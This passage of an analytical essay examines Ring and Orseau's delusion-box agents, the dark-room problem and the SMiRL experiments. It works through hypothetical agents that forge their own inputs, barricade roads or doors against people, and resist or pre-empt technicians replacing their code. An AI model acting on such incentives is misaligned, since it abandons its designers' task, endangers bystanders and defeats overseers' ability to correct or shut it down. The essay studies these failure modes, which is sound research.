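*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a related bound on the total probability that the predictor assigns, over all steps, to anything other than the true observation, including at steps where its best guess is correct. The total is at most the length of the true program times ln 2, or 693 for a 1,000-bit world. The probability assigned to wrong observations does not shrink steadily from step to step. Hutter notes that after a long run of ones, the predictor assigns a higher probability to a change at step 2^20 than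 at a comparable random step, because a short program can pick out that number. The prediction-seeking agent loses nothing by this as long as a one remains its best guess.

The limit on mistakes also shows why no program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. If a program could compute the predictor's guesses, another program could run it and always output the opposite. This second program would be a deterministic world in which the predictor was wrong at every step, which contradicts the limit. Leike and Hutter use this kind of argument to prove that M is not computable. Ring and Orseau write that the agent must replace its inputs with its predictions, but a box that runs only ordinary programs cannot compute those predictions in general. The agent avoids this problem by ordering a simple input, such as a black picture.

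The proof depends on this agent's guesses being separate from its actions. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers the case where AIXI has to predict a sequence, so that its guesses are its actions. Each mistake is then guaranteed to eliminate only one program, rather than half of the remaining weight, and the resulting bound for a 1,000-bit sequence is roughly 2^1000 mistakes. The paper calls this bound weak and suggests that a bound proportional to the program's length probably exists. The prediction-seeking agent avoids this problem because it sees the true observation after every guess, so the halving argument holds whatever actions it takes.

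### The argument that it will use the box

Ring and Orseau start from the number of mistakes the agent makes while learning, which is about log₂(1/ρ(q)) for a world q with weight ρ(q). The true world is one of many possible worlds that contain a delusion box, and the weight of this class is the sum of its members' weights. The class therefore has more weight than the true world alone, so the agent makes fewer mistakes learning that there is a box than learning everything about the world.

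Suppose the true world, including the junction, the traffic and the filter, has a prior weight of 2^(−1000), while all the worlds with a working filter together have a weight of 2^(−20). The agent may make about 1,000 mistakes while learning the true world, but it makes only about 20 while learning that there is a filter. When it discovers the filter, most of its mistakes about the traffic are still ahead.

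Finally, once the worlds with a box have more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output a predictable sequence. It loses the true observations, but it has no use for them because they could only lead it to predict wrongly.

### How the agent finds out about the box

The comparison of 20 mistakes with 1,000 needs a qualification, because the limit on mistakes applies to a single program, while the worlds with a filter are many programs that disagree about the traffic. Each of these worlds also has a twin with the same traffic and no filter. While the agent leaves the filter alone, the two produce identical pictures, so the agent can't learn which one it is in by watching the junction. It might make hundreds of mistakes about the traffic without becoming any more confident that it has a filter.

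The figure of 20 is correct once the agent starts sending programs to the filter. If it orders a black picture, every world with a working filter predicts a black picture, whatever the traffic. Together, these worlds act like a single program with a weight of 2^(−20), and they lose no weight as long as black pictures keep arriving. An agent that orders black pictures from the start will therefore make at most 20 mistakes. The informed agent can do this at once because it knows the filter works. The learning agent has to experiment first or find indirect evidence, such as the camera's manual.

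Ring and Orseau do not explain the threshold of one half either, but the reason is simple. If the worlds with a filter hold more than half of the weight and the agent orders a black picture, then "black" has a probability above 1/2, so the agent will guess it. This doesn't mean the agent should order one. Suppose it gives the filter a probability of 0.6 and guesses real pictures correctly 90 percent of the time. It would then predict better at the next step if it left the filter alone.

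Over a longer horizon, the agent might well try the filter even if it thinks the filter is much less likely to exist. Suppose it gives the filter a probability of only 1 percent. It can order a black picture and still guess a picture of traffic. If there is no filter, the order has no effect and the guess is as good as it would have been without the order. If there is one, the picture comes out black and the guess is wrong. But a black picture would be extremely unlikely without a working filter, so the agent is now almost certain that it has one and can guess correctly from then on.

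Trying the filter therefore adds at most one mistake. It is worthwhile whenever the agent would otherwise expect to make more than one mistake within its horizon. For an agent that is right 90 percent of the time, that is any horizon longer than ten steps. The agent's credence that the filter works hardly matters, as long as it is well above the chance of a black picture appearing by coincidence. Ring and Orseau's conclusion thus holds under weaker conditions than their threshold suggests, at least when a single observation can be as distinctive as a picture. An agent with a contrived prior could still avoid the filter, for example if it expects the camera to produce random noise forever after any use of the filter.

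### Deterministic and random worlds

The argument about mistakes made during learning applies only while the agent still has mistakes to make. In a deterministic world, it eventually makes its last one, after which it guesses every real picture correctly and can't do better with the filter. The informed agent is then indifferent, and the alphabetical tie-breaking rule decides whether it uses the filter. The learning agent always has slight doubt about the next picture, so it may still prefer black pictures if it is surer of those, although the box no longer gives it any actual advantage. Ring and Orseau say without qualification that the agent will use the box, which is too strong for an agent that has finished learning.

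The outcome therefore depends on when the agent discovers the filter. If it learns to predict the traffic first, it may never have a reason to use the filter. If it finds the filter early, it never learns to predict the traffic, and switching the filter off would expose it to all the mistakes it has so far avoided.

The agent's incentive to manipulate its input is permanent if that input is random. Suppose the camera shows a light that is on or off at each step according to a fair coin flip. Any guess has a 1/2 chance of being right, so over m steps the agent can expect m/2 mistakes if it watches the light and almost none if it uses the filter to show itself only black pictures. Learning can't improve its guesses about the light, so it never has a reason to switch the filter off.

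An agent whose prior contains only deterministic programs can still represent a coin because, as Hutter explains, a weighted mixture of such programs covers random worlds to within a constant factor. For example, some programs contain a list of flips and print them one by one. Each flip eliminates about half of these programs' weight, and the remaining programs are still evenly divided about the next flip. The limit of log₂(1/ρ(q)) does not apply here, because a typical infinite sequence of flips has no finite program.

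Most real sequences are partly random. Leike and Hutter state that if an observer who knows the true probabilities expects to make E mistakes, Solomonoff induction will make E + O(√E), so the excess grows no faster than the square root of E. Suppose this observer would guess one picture in ten wrongly, or 100,000 in a million steps. If the true world has a prior weight of 2^(−1000), Hutter's explicit bound implies that the agent will make on average at most about 17,400 more mistakes. As chance causes more mistakes, the share due to the agent's ignorance shrinks toward zero. The filter removes both kinds of mistake. But chance gives the agent a permanent incentive to use the filter only if it keeps causing mistakes, since Hutter shows in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that the predictor makes finitely many mistakes whenever the informed observer does.

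Hibbard gives a different reason for the agent to use the box, that it generates more predictable observations than the environment does. This reason suits random worlds better than the one about mistakes made while learning, because it does not depend on how much the agent still has to learn. Hibbard also holds that our universe is fundamentally stochastic and that no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. If so, the incentive to use the box is normally permanent. Even in a deterministic universe, a real road junction would take so many bits to describe that the agent might keep making mistakes beyond the period that matters to its designers.

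### How far ahead the agent looks

A short horizon can keep the agent from using the box. Suppose each observation is a single bit, so one surprise is only weak evidence, and the agent makes the full 20 mistakes in the first 20 steps while learning to expect the box's output. Without the box, the agent mispredicts once every ten steps in the deterministic world until it has made 1,000 mistakes, and half the time forever in the random world. The table gives the number of mistakes an informed agent would expect within its horizon.

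| Horizon (steps) | Honest prediction, deterministic world | Honest prediction, coin flips | Using the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 20 |

The box is the better choice for horizons above 200 steps in the deterministic world and above 40 steps in the random one. An agent with a horizon of 100 steps in the deterministic world will therefore predict honestly. Its horizon moves forward with it, so it makes the same comparison at every step and reaches the same answer. It eventually makes all 1,000 mistakes, although choosing the box would have limited them to 20, because no more than ten ever fall within its horizon.

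With a horizon of a million steps, honest prediction in the deterministic world is right at least 99.9 percent of the time. The agent will still use the box, because doing so avoids 980 mistakes and it maximises correct predictions. In the random world, the number of mistakes avoided keeps growing with the horizon, so a longer horizon gives the agent more reason to use the box.

### Blindness

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to forge only its reward, so it can keep observing the world. The prediction-seeking agent has to predict the whole observation, and it will make mistakes if the filter lets through anything it can't predict. Even without a box, an agent that is always sure of its next observation has stopped learning about the world, because an observation it was certain to receive tells it nothing new.

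The agent could still get some information about the world if it accepted a few prediction mistakes. For example, it could program the filter to output a white picture whenever there is an accident at the junction and a black one otherwise. If accidents happen once in 1,000 steps, it would guess "black" every time and make one mistake per 1,000 steps. But nothing at the junction affects its utility while the filter is running, so it has no reason to accept even that one mistake. If something in the world can damage its code, however, the agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to protect itself but can't gain information without making mistakes.

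The goal-seeking agent is also blind while it plays its forged string, although it may still see a little if its goal depends on only part of each observation. A robot whose goal concerns the centre of the picture could forge only the centre and still see the edges. Ring and Orseau remark that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents resemble human drug users more than the reinforcement-learning agent does, because they lose touch with the world.

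An agent that controls its own inputs can still be controlled by others. Orseau and Ring consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's memory. The agent could detect a false history that contained actions it would never have taken. But in a deterministic world, after its last mistake, the prediction-seeking agent can settle into behaviour that a program can reproduce. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done and write a false history containing only those actions. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments could do this infinitely often.

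### The two agents compared

Both agents replace true observations with false ones, but the goal-seeking agent does so to save time and the prediction-seeking agent does so to avoid surprise. The table shows the consequences of this difference, assuming nothing threatens either agent's code.

| | Goal-seeking agent | Prediction-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| False input it needs | The shortest string of observations that satisfies its goal | Any sequence it can easily guess, such as black pictures |
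| How long it needs it | For the length of that string, once | While honest prediction would still bring mistakes, which in a random world means forever |
| What triggers use of the box | A credence above 2^(k−ℓ), where k is the length of the string and ℓ the length of the honest work | For Ring and Orseau, a credence above 1/2; with distinctive observations, the prospect of more than one honest mistake within the horizon |
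| Effect of a more difficult world | Each extra step of honest work halves the threshold, but randomness matters only if it affects the time or success of the work | A world that is hard to learn gives a temporary incentive, and a random world gives a permanent one |
| What happens afterwards | It can gain no more utility and has no reason to keep the box running | It gains utility at every step and has a lasting reason to keep the box running |

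## Predictable surroundings and the dark-room problem

The prediction-seeking agent gains utility from any input it guesses correctly, whatever made the input easy to guess. It can therefore gain as much utility without a delusion box by going somewhere uneventful or simplifying its surroundings.

Suppose the camera at the road junction is mounted on a robot that can drive but has no filter to program. At the junction, the robot guesses 90 percent of the pictures correctly. Twenty steps away there is a windowless cupboard, and on the way there it would guess only half correctly. It would make ten mistakes on the way and none in the cupboard, so it will leave the junction if its horizon is longer than 100 steps.

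The robot could also drag barriers across the road so that the camera showed only empty tarmac. If this takes 60 steps, again with half of the guesses wrong, the robot makes 30 mistakes in the process, but it reduces its total mistakes over any horizon longer than 300 steps. The robot prefers the cupboard because that option involves fewer mistakes. If someone locks the cupboard, the robot's best option over a long horizon is to close the road. The designers lose their traffic forecast either way, but closing the road also harms everyone who uses it.

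Orseau told Muehlhauser in 2013 that an agent seeking to predict all possible futures might jump into a trap where its observations were the same whatever it did, since its predictions would then be optimal. A prediction-seeking agent doesn't need such a complete trap, because its utility depends only on the observation that follows the action it actually takes. A cupboard with an open door is enough if the robot stays inside. The agents that Cohen and Hutter studied fall into traps because they explore everything, whereas a prediction-seeking agent may have a reason to look for one.

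### The same puzzle about brains

Neuroscientists have argued about a similar problem for years. According to predictive processing, a family of theories about the mind, brains work by minimising the error in their predictions of what they sense. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle extends this idea to all living things. It holds that they minimise free energy, a quantity never smaller than the surprise of their sensory input. Surprise here means −log₂ p, where p is the input's probability under the organism's model. An input with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries ten.

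Surprise is a finer measure than Ring and Orseau's. A correct guess gives their agent utility 1 whether the guess had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, while the surprise is 0.97 bits in the first case and 0.01 in the second. But agents using either measure would seem to behave the same way. A dark, silent room offers almost no surprises, so an animal that minimised surprise should apparently find one and stay there, which animals plainly don't do.

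*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this puzzle as a conversation. Thornton, who plays the information theorist, says that an agent which takes probabilities from the raw frequencies of its sensory data should go to the nearest dark room and stay there. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise exists only in relation to a model. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensory input alone, but the relevant quantity is H(s | m), the average surprise given the model m that the creature embodies. Evolution has given most animals models of a rich and changing world, so these animals find darkness surprising and leave. Friston counts animals that live in caves as real dark-room agents.

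Suppose an animal expects darkness with probability 0.01 and light with probability 0.99, spread evenly over 16 scenes. Each moment of darkness then has a surprise of 6.6 bits, and each bright scene about 4.0. This animal is therefore less surprised in a meadow where the 16 scenes appear in random order than in a dark room, even though the dark room is much easier to predict.

Thornton objects that the answer now depends entirely on where the probabilities come from. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium that all minimise surprise and all see a pink blob in the corner of the picture. The first judges pixels by how light falls on solid objects, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second takes its probabilities from the image itself, finds blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag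 in a back room. The fourth knows about football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. The philosopher Clark answers that selection would narrow the choice, because only robots that behaved suitably would survive.

### Whether the expectations explain anything

Sun and Firestone renewed the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They first reject the obvious answer, that hunger would drive the animal out, because hunger in a dark room is highly predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast for someone lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". Because he can predict this, prediction error alone gives him no reason to get up.

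Sun and Firestone then object to Friston's reply that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger in them. They argue that this is either false, because people make no such predictions, or trivially true, because one could explain any behaviour in the same way. For example, one could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, to which Noam Chomsky had replied that "reinforcement" then explains nothing.

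They raise another difficulty that bears more directly on artificial agents. An animal can remove a mismatch between its prediction and the world by changing either one. A thirsty animal that predicts it will drink could find water, or it could stop predicting that it will drink, which may be easier. Suppose the expectations of the animal in the meadow count for as much as 100 past observations, one dark and 99 bright, and that it updates them with everything it sees. After only six more dark observations, it has counted darkness seven times and each bright scene about 6.2 times. Darkness is now less surprising than any bright scene, so the animal does better to stay in the dark.

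In *Controlled Optimism*, one of two replies the journal published, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that some predictions are optimistic and resist evidence. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, so it forages. Whether evidence changes a prediction depends on the prediction's precision, meaning the confidence attached to it, which may be innate or come from habit or other people. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may revise this expectation after enough bad results, so that something like a goal turns into something like a belief. In the meadow example, precision corresponds roughly to how many observations the animal's expectations count as. If they counted as 100,000 observations in the same proportions, darkness would have to last 5,188 steps before the animal preferred it. High precision delays the retreat to the dark room, but the retreat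 is ruled out only if the expectation never changes in response to evidence.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues appeal to the long run instead. Their agent minimises the free energy it expects over a whole sequence of future observations and actions. This quantity includes a term that rewards gaining information, so the agent leaves the room to learn, although its prediction error rises for a while. The same reasoning would not move the robot in the cupboard, because learning about traffic improves its later guesses only if it expects to see traffic again, and it can stay in the cupboard for good. A term that rewards information whether or not it improves prediction would get the robot out, but it would also give the robot a second source of utility.

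In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer both replies. They argue that an outcome counts as optimistic only for someone who wants it, so optimistic predictions bring back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem, because someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep an eye on them, whereas a mechanism that acts to fulfil predictions should make them drink more. In an unpublished letter, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) also objects that the theory has "no desires, no drives, no reward signals" to explain motivation.

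Later defenders have partly changed the wording. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) dismisses the dark-room complaint because a model may or may not specify dark rooms as characteristic of the agent. But it also rejects talk of optimism, because an agent whose model favoured dark rooms would be equally "optimistic" in seeking them. In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026), a review of a textbook that Friston co-wrote, Lundh thinks that the objection misses its target because an organism's model contains preferences as well as predictions. Lundh adds that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. This seems right, and by saying it Lundh concedes much of what Sun and Firestone wanted.

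### Expectations as a second goal

In terms of utility functions, the dispute is easier to settle. Let U(o) be any utility that depends on the latest observation, and give the agent a fixed model in which the probability of o is

p(o | m) = 2^U(o) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The surprise of o is then log₂ Z − U(o). Since Z never changes, the observation with the least surprise is the one with the highest utility, and minimising surprise is the same as maximising U. For example, if a signed receipt has utility 1 and its absence has utility 0, the model gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and their surprises are 0.58 and 1.58 bits. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* makes the general point that one can recast any scheme for optimising an objective as surprise minimisation, by writing the optimal values into the agent's preferences.

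An agent with fixed expectations is therefore not a pure prediction-seeker. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same distinction from within free-energy theory. In its account, minimising free energy without preferences only brings the agent's model into line with its environment, and adding preferences solves the dark-room problem.

The prior of a universal agent can't play this role for long, because the agent revises its beliefs with every observation. Suppose a prediction-seeking robot enters the cupboard with a credence of only 2^(−30) that it will stay dark. The limit on mistakes implies that the robot will guess wrongly at most 30 times before it reliably guesses "dark". To keep the robot out permanently, its designers would need to score its observations against a model that it cannot revise, which amounts to giving it a goal.

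Such a goal gets the agent out of the dark room, but doesn't remove its incentive to fake its inputs. The expected inputs are still observations, so a delusion box can supply them. For example, an agent that expects daylight can program the box to show daylight. Friston says real creatures have models that predict they will wander through changing sensory states, but the box can supply changing inputs too. Sun and Firestone's "Homeostatic Room" similarly gives the body everything it expects, using a thermostat and an intravenous drip with the right balance of electrolytes. They think a surprise-minimiser should find this room ideal, but a person would probably leave it.

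Fixed expectations change when an agent has reason to forge its inputs. Suppose the animal that expects 16 bright scenes with equal probability cannot change its expectations. If its world is dark half of the time, its average surprise is 5.3 bits per step, and a box that always showed one of the bright scenes would reduce this by 1.3 bits. If its world is always bright, the box would not reduce its surprise, even though the scenes come in random order. The pure prediction-seeker would still use the box there, because it would otherwise keep guessing wrong. An agent with built-in expectations has reason to forge its inputs only when its surroundings fall short of those expectations. Unfortunately, this is also when its designers most want it to act. For example, a hungry animal that could forge the signals of a full stomach would stop looking for food.

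Evolution limits how much animals manipulate their own inputs, because those that fooled themselves about food would starve. Friston relies on this selection when he says that a dark-room agent can exist only if a creature can survive indefinitely in dark rooms. Such selection does not prevent the same behavior in a machine that people keep supplied with power.

Rewards can also create a version of the dark-room problem. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that an agent that has found a highly rewarding state will try to remain in it, and gives the example of a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes so that it can keep washing them. An agent with preferences seeks whatever supplies its preferred inputs, so unlike an agent that seeks a dark room, it may make its surroundings more disorderly.

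### Experiments with surprise-minimising agents

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested what an agent would learn if its only reward was for familiar states. During each episode of a game, their program fits a probability model to the states seen so far. The agent's reward for a new state is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the program then adds the new state to the model. The agent also sees the model's parameters, so it can learn how its present actions will affect what counts as familiar later. For example, suppose one cell of a Tetris board has been empty in nine frames out of ten. If the model treats each cell separately, that cell contributes log 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward when it is empty and log 0.1, or −2.30, when it is filled.

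Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments, in which disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and the board soon fills up if the agent does nothing. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while objects flew at it. The game results are averages over six training runs and the humanoid results over twelve. Agents that sought novelty did worse on these tasks. They made increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

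Berseth and colleagues measured instability by comparing the entropy of the states that three agents visited: a novelty-seeker, SMiRL and a random agent. The table shows how the first two differed from the random agent in some of the games. A negative sum of the two differences indicates an unstable game.

| Game | Novelty-seeker | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
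| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, such as Gravitar and Berzerk, where the sum is positive. The measure is partly circular, since a game counts as more unstable the better SMiRL is at reducing entropy in it. But Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the underlying contrast with two simple games. In one, butterflies moved at random around a map, and the surprise-minimising agent learned to catch them, which left fewer moving things to surprise it. In the other, a static maze, the same kind of agent stood still. A surprise-maximising agent found its way through the maze but avoided the butterflies.

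Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that chooses between the two objectives at the start of each episode. It favours whichever objective moves the entropy of its states further, in either direction, from what a random agent would produce. This agent consistently reached the goal of the maze, but it escaped the dark room only because it could stop minimising surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) argue similarly, in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, that built-in expectations would remove the dark-room problem, but that SMiRL has to rely on unstable surroundings because its reward contains no preferences.

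One of the SMiRL experiments also shows that expectations can act as a goal. Berseth and colleagues put pictures of a desired Tetris board into the model before play began, and the agent arranged its blocks to resemble them, producing a box in one case and a checkerboard in another. The agent still used the same algorithm to maximise the probability of its states, but the designers had decided in advance which states would be probable.

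Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, extended the method to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Their agent minimises the entropy of the states it infers rather than of the images it receives. It learned to find moving objects and bring them under control. Such an agent can't achieve its goal just by looking away from an object, because it then becomes less certain where the object is.

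### When seeking predictability does harm

SMiRL succeeded in Tetris and on the cliff, where the designers' goal, to avoid losing or falling, was itself a stable condition. Berseth and colleagues suggest that SMiRL should help with tasks where success means avoiding unpredictable situations. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied this idea to simulated energy pricing, where steadiness is valuable in itself. Adding SMiRL's reward to the ordinary one, with a weight of about 0.12, made energy use more consistent. The traffic forecaster's designers, by contrast, want it to pay attention to something unpredictable.

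The agents also had no easy way to make their inputs predictable without acting on the world. A Tetris player that sees the whole board cannot look away from it, and its moves change what it sees only by changing the board. With a delusion box, the agent could have shown itself an empty board while the real one filled up. The experiments show what a prediction-seeker does when acting on the world is the best way to make its inputs predictable, so they don't contradict Ring and Orseau's argument.

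That can be dangerous as well as useful. People are among the least predictable things in most surroundings, and the reward for familiar states doesn't distinguish a person from a butterfly. Even an agent that has retreated to a quiet place may have reason to interfere with others. Suppose a cleaner opens the cupboard door at random about once every 200 steps, and the robot guesses wrong each time. If barring the door leads to only one mistake, it is worthwhile for a horizon of more than 200 steps.

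A designer might try to make the robot useful by removing its delusion box and locking the cupboard. This works if the remaining way to reduce surprise is to do the task, as in Tetris. At the road junction, the remaining way is to use the barriers. With the box and the cupboard, the robot was useless, but it could satisfy its utility function without disturbing anyone.

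## Agents whose own code can be changed

Nothing in the environment could damage the code of the agents discussed so far. A cleaner who opens the door of the robot's dark cupboard makes the robot guess wrong once but cannot reprogram it. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die.

### A program stored in the world

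The agent's code is now in the inner environment, although an external, infinitely fast computer still runs it. Each action has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and the agent's proposed code for the next step. The environment returns an observation and a program c, which may differ from the code the agent proposed. The program c then chooses the next action. The delusion box can falsify the observation but not c, because c is the program that actually runs.

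Equation (3) assumed that the agent would take the best action at every later step. An agent that might be a different program by then can't assume this, so Ring and Orseau replace the maximum with whatever the returned program would do:

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |hao|) · u(hao) + v(hao, c(hao))]

Here o includes c, and c(hao) is the action that c chooses after the history hao. The utility function u stays the same, so the agent judges its successors by its present u. Suppose one action yields utility 1 now but leads to a successor that earns nothing for the next ten steps. Another yields 0.6 now and leaves the code intact, so the agent earns 0.6 at each of those steps too. The first action totals 1 and the second 6.6, so the agent protects its code without having to be programmed to fear death.

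### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau define a survival agent as a standard of comparison. Its utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise, and it has the same flat horizon as the reinforcement-learning agent. It benefits from exploring when it can do so safely, because understanding its surroundings helps it avoid more dangers.

They argue, however, that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is always safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it won't find out if action 0 later becomes harmless, or even becomes the only escape from a worse threat. They reuse Orseau's proof that AIXI can stop exploring too early.

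An agent can learn from being deleted for one step, but not from being deleted forever. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations. They prove that AIXI becomes ever more confident of surviving on the course it follows, whatever the true risk, because each step it survives is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted its death. Suppose an agent starts with equal credence in a safe world and in one where it has a 1 percent chance of dying at each step. After it survives 500 steps, its credence in the dangerous world is below 1 percent, even if it lives in that world and the next step is as dangerous as the first. The agent may still expect to die from actions it has avoided.

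### Why the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like it

Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a box (the one that knows its environment) is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. Their argument covers a special case in which only two programs can run, the original and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same ordinary action, makes the box output 0, and chooses itself as the next program, so the original can never run again. They also assume that the agent can forge its reward while still receiving all the information from the inner environment.

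While the original code runs, the agent sets its reward to 1, since anything less would not be optimal. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. (Strictly, the reward depends on the program that chose the current action, and the survival agent's utility on the program returned afterwards. This matters only at the edge of the horizon.)

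The box also frees the agent's ordinary actions for self-protection. A robot that earns its reward by working has to weigh each precaution against lost work, but a robot with a box receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever its arms are doing, so it will take any precaution that lowers its risk of deletion at all. If that risk is 0.1 percent per step, the robot can expect a total reward of about 632 over the next 1,000 steps. Removing the risk would raise the total to 1,000.

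Much of this depends on what happens after the agent's death. If the simpleton left the box showing a reward of 1, the agent would have no reason to prevent its own replacement. Martin and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in agents without a box. They prove that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. An informed agent with rewards between 0 and 1 therefore tries to avoid death. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes zero the best possible reward, so the agent seeks death, even though adding or subtracting a constant normally leaves behaviour unchanged. A box would make that agent indifferent, because it could give itself a reward of 0 while alive.

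Ring and Orseau also say that real reinforcement-learning agents with a box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and that learning agents should do so in the limit. They argue for these extensions in less detail. The first is plausible wherever an agent that lost its code would also lose its forged reward. The second again assumes that the agent explores enough.

### The goal-seeking agent under threat

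Ring and Orseau offer no numbered statement about the goal-seeking agent, whose case they call "less clear" because so much depends on the goal. The forged string generally blinds the agent, which may need to see the world to survive. The agent might first reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box there. It might instead pursue the goal honestly, but if that is dangerous, it may choose the box.

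The agent's choice between these options depends partly on how strongly it prefers speed. Suppose the robot with the parcel knows that its box works and that someone may wipe its code at each step. It can forge the delivery in three steps, or first spend one step entering a cupboard where nobody can reach it. The extra step halves the value of success, so the robot hides only if the risk exceeds 29 percent per step.

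The heating controller, which has to feed itself a reading of 20 degrees for 1,000 steps, has much more reason to seek safety. If it can lock its cabinet in one step, it will do so whenever the risk exceeds 0.07 percent per step. At a risk of 1 percent, it would take up to 14 steps to make itself safe. The longer an agent needs to forge its goal, the more reason it has to hide, bargain or remove whoever threatens it, even though it will gain utility only once.

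A threat can also lead the agent to do its real task, if seeing the world protects it. Suppose the agent could avoid every attack by watching for it. The parcel robot would need ten steps for the real delivery, so it still prefers the box unless its chance of surviving three blind steps is below 1/128. The heating controller saves only five steps by forging, so it heats the room if its chance of surviving 1,000 blind steps is below 1/32, which corresponds to a risk above about 0.35 percent per step. If the real task is dangerous too, each cut-off is multiplied by the chance of surviving that task.

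Ring and Orseau conclude that all three agents that use the box "become mere survival agents". This is too strong for the goal-seeking agent, which no longer needs its code once it has reached its goal.

### The prediction-seeking agent under threat

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau consider another special case with two programs. This time the simpleton sets the box to pass on the real observations. In a complex world, these observations lead to many prediction errors, so the agent does best by preventing the simpleton from replacing it. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal prediction-seeking agent and the optimal survival agent "will behave similarly". This conclusion is weaker than the equivalence they claim for the reinforcement-learning agent, and again they don't present it as a numbered statement.

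The argument works only with this particular simpleton. The simpleton from the reinforcement-learning case outputs 0 forever, and no input is easier to predict, so a prediction-seeking agent would lose nothing by becoming it. Even replacement by the new simpleton adds at most 1,000 mistakes in a deterministic world that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If the observations are coin flips, replacement halves the agent's future utility. The agent's incentive to survive therefore depends on how unpredictable the world would be without the box.

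The "cruel dilemma" arises because looking out for threats causes mistakes. Suppose the camera agent at the road junction plans 1,000 steps ahead and guesses half of the real pictures wrongly. At each step, there is a 0.1 percent chance that a technician replaces its code. If the agent shows itself only black pictures, it can expect about 184 mistakes, all after its replacement. If it looks at one real picture in every ten, and can stop any technician it sees coming, it can expect about 50, so it will look. If the risk is only 0.01 percent, it can expect about 24 mistakes when it shows itself only black pictures, so it will do that and accept the danger.

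The agent could also use the box as an alarm for technicians, just as it could use it to report accidents, though Ring and Orseau do not discuss this option. At a risk of 0.1 percent per step, the alarm causes only about one mistake within the horizon. But the agent must already know what a technician looks like, and it can't learn this while it is blind. The dilemma is therefore severe mainly for an agent that is still learning. Ring and Orseau say only that such an agent will "probably" find the box appealing.

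### The Simpleton Gambit

An agent might also give up its code voluntarily. In the companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), the environment can read the agent's code but not write it. The paper introduces the Simpleton Gambit to discuss whether reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* entry, the agent can get more reward than it could in any other way, but only by making itself unable to take any further actions apart from some default. The entry concludes that a utility maximiser would accept. If it mistakenly accepts when there is no such reward, it receives very little and can no longer do anything about it.

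The definitions in the delusion paper imply how a goal-seeking agent would choose. Suppose a terminal in the corridor displays an offer to show the parcel robot its three images if the robot replaces its own code with a simpleton. The robot needs no code after reaching its goal, so it loses nothing by accepting a genuine offer, but accepting a false one leaves it unable to make the delivery. For the ten-step delivery, it accepts if it thinks the probability that the offer is genuine is above 1/128. This is twice the threshold for trying the box when a failed attempt delays the robot by only one step, so the irreversibility makes the robot only slightly more careful.

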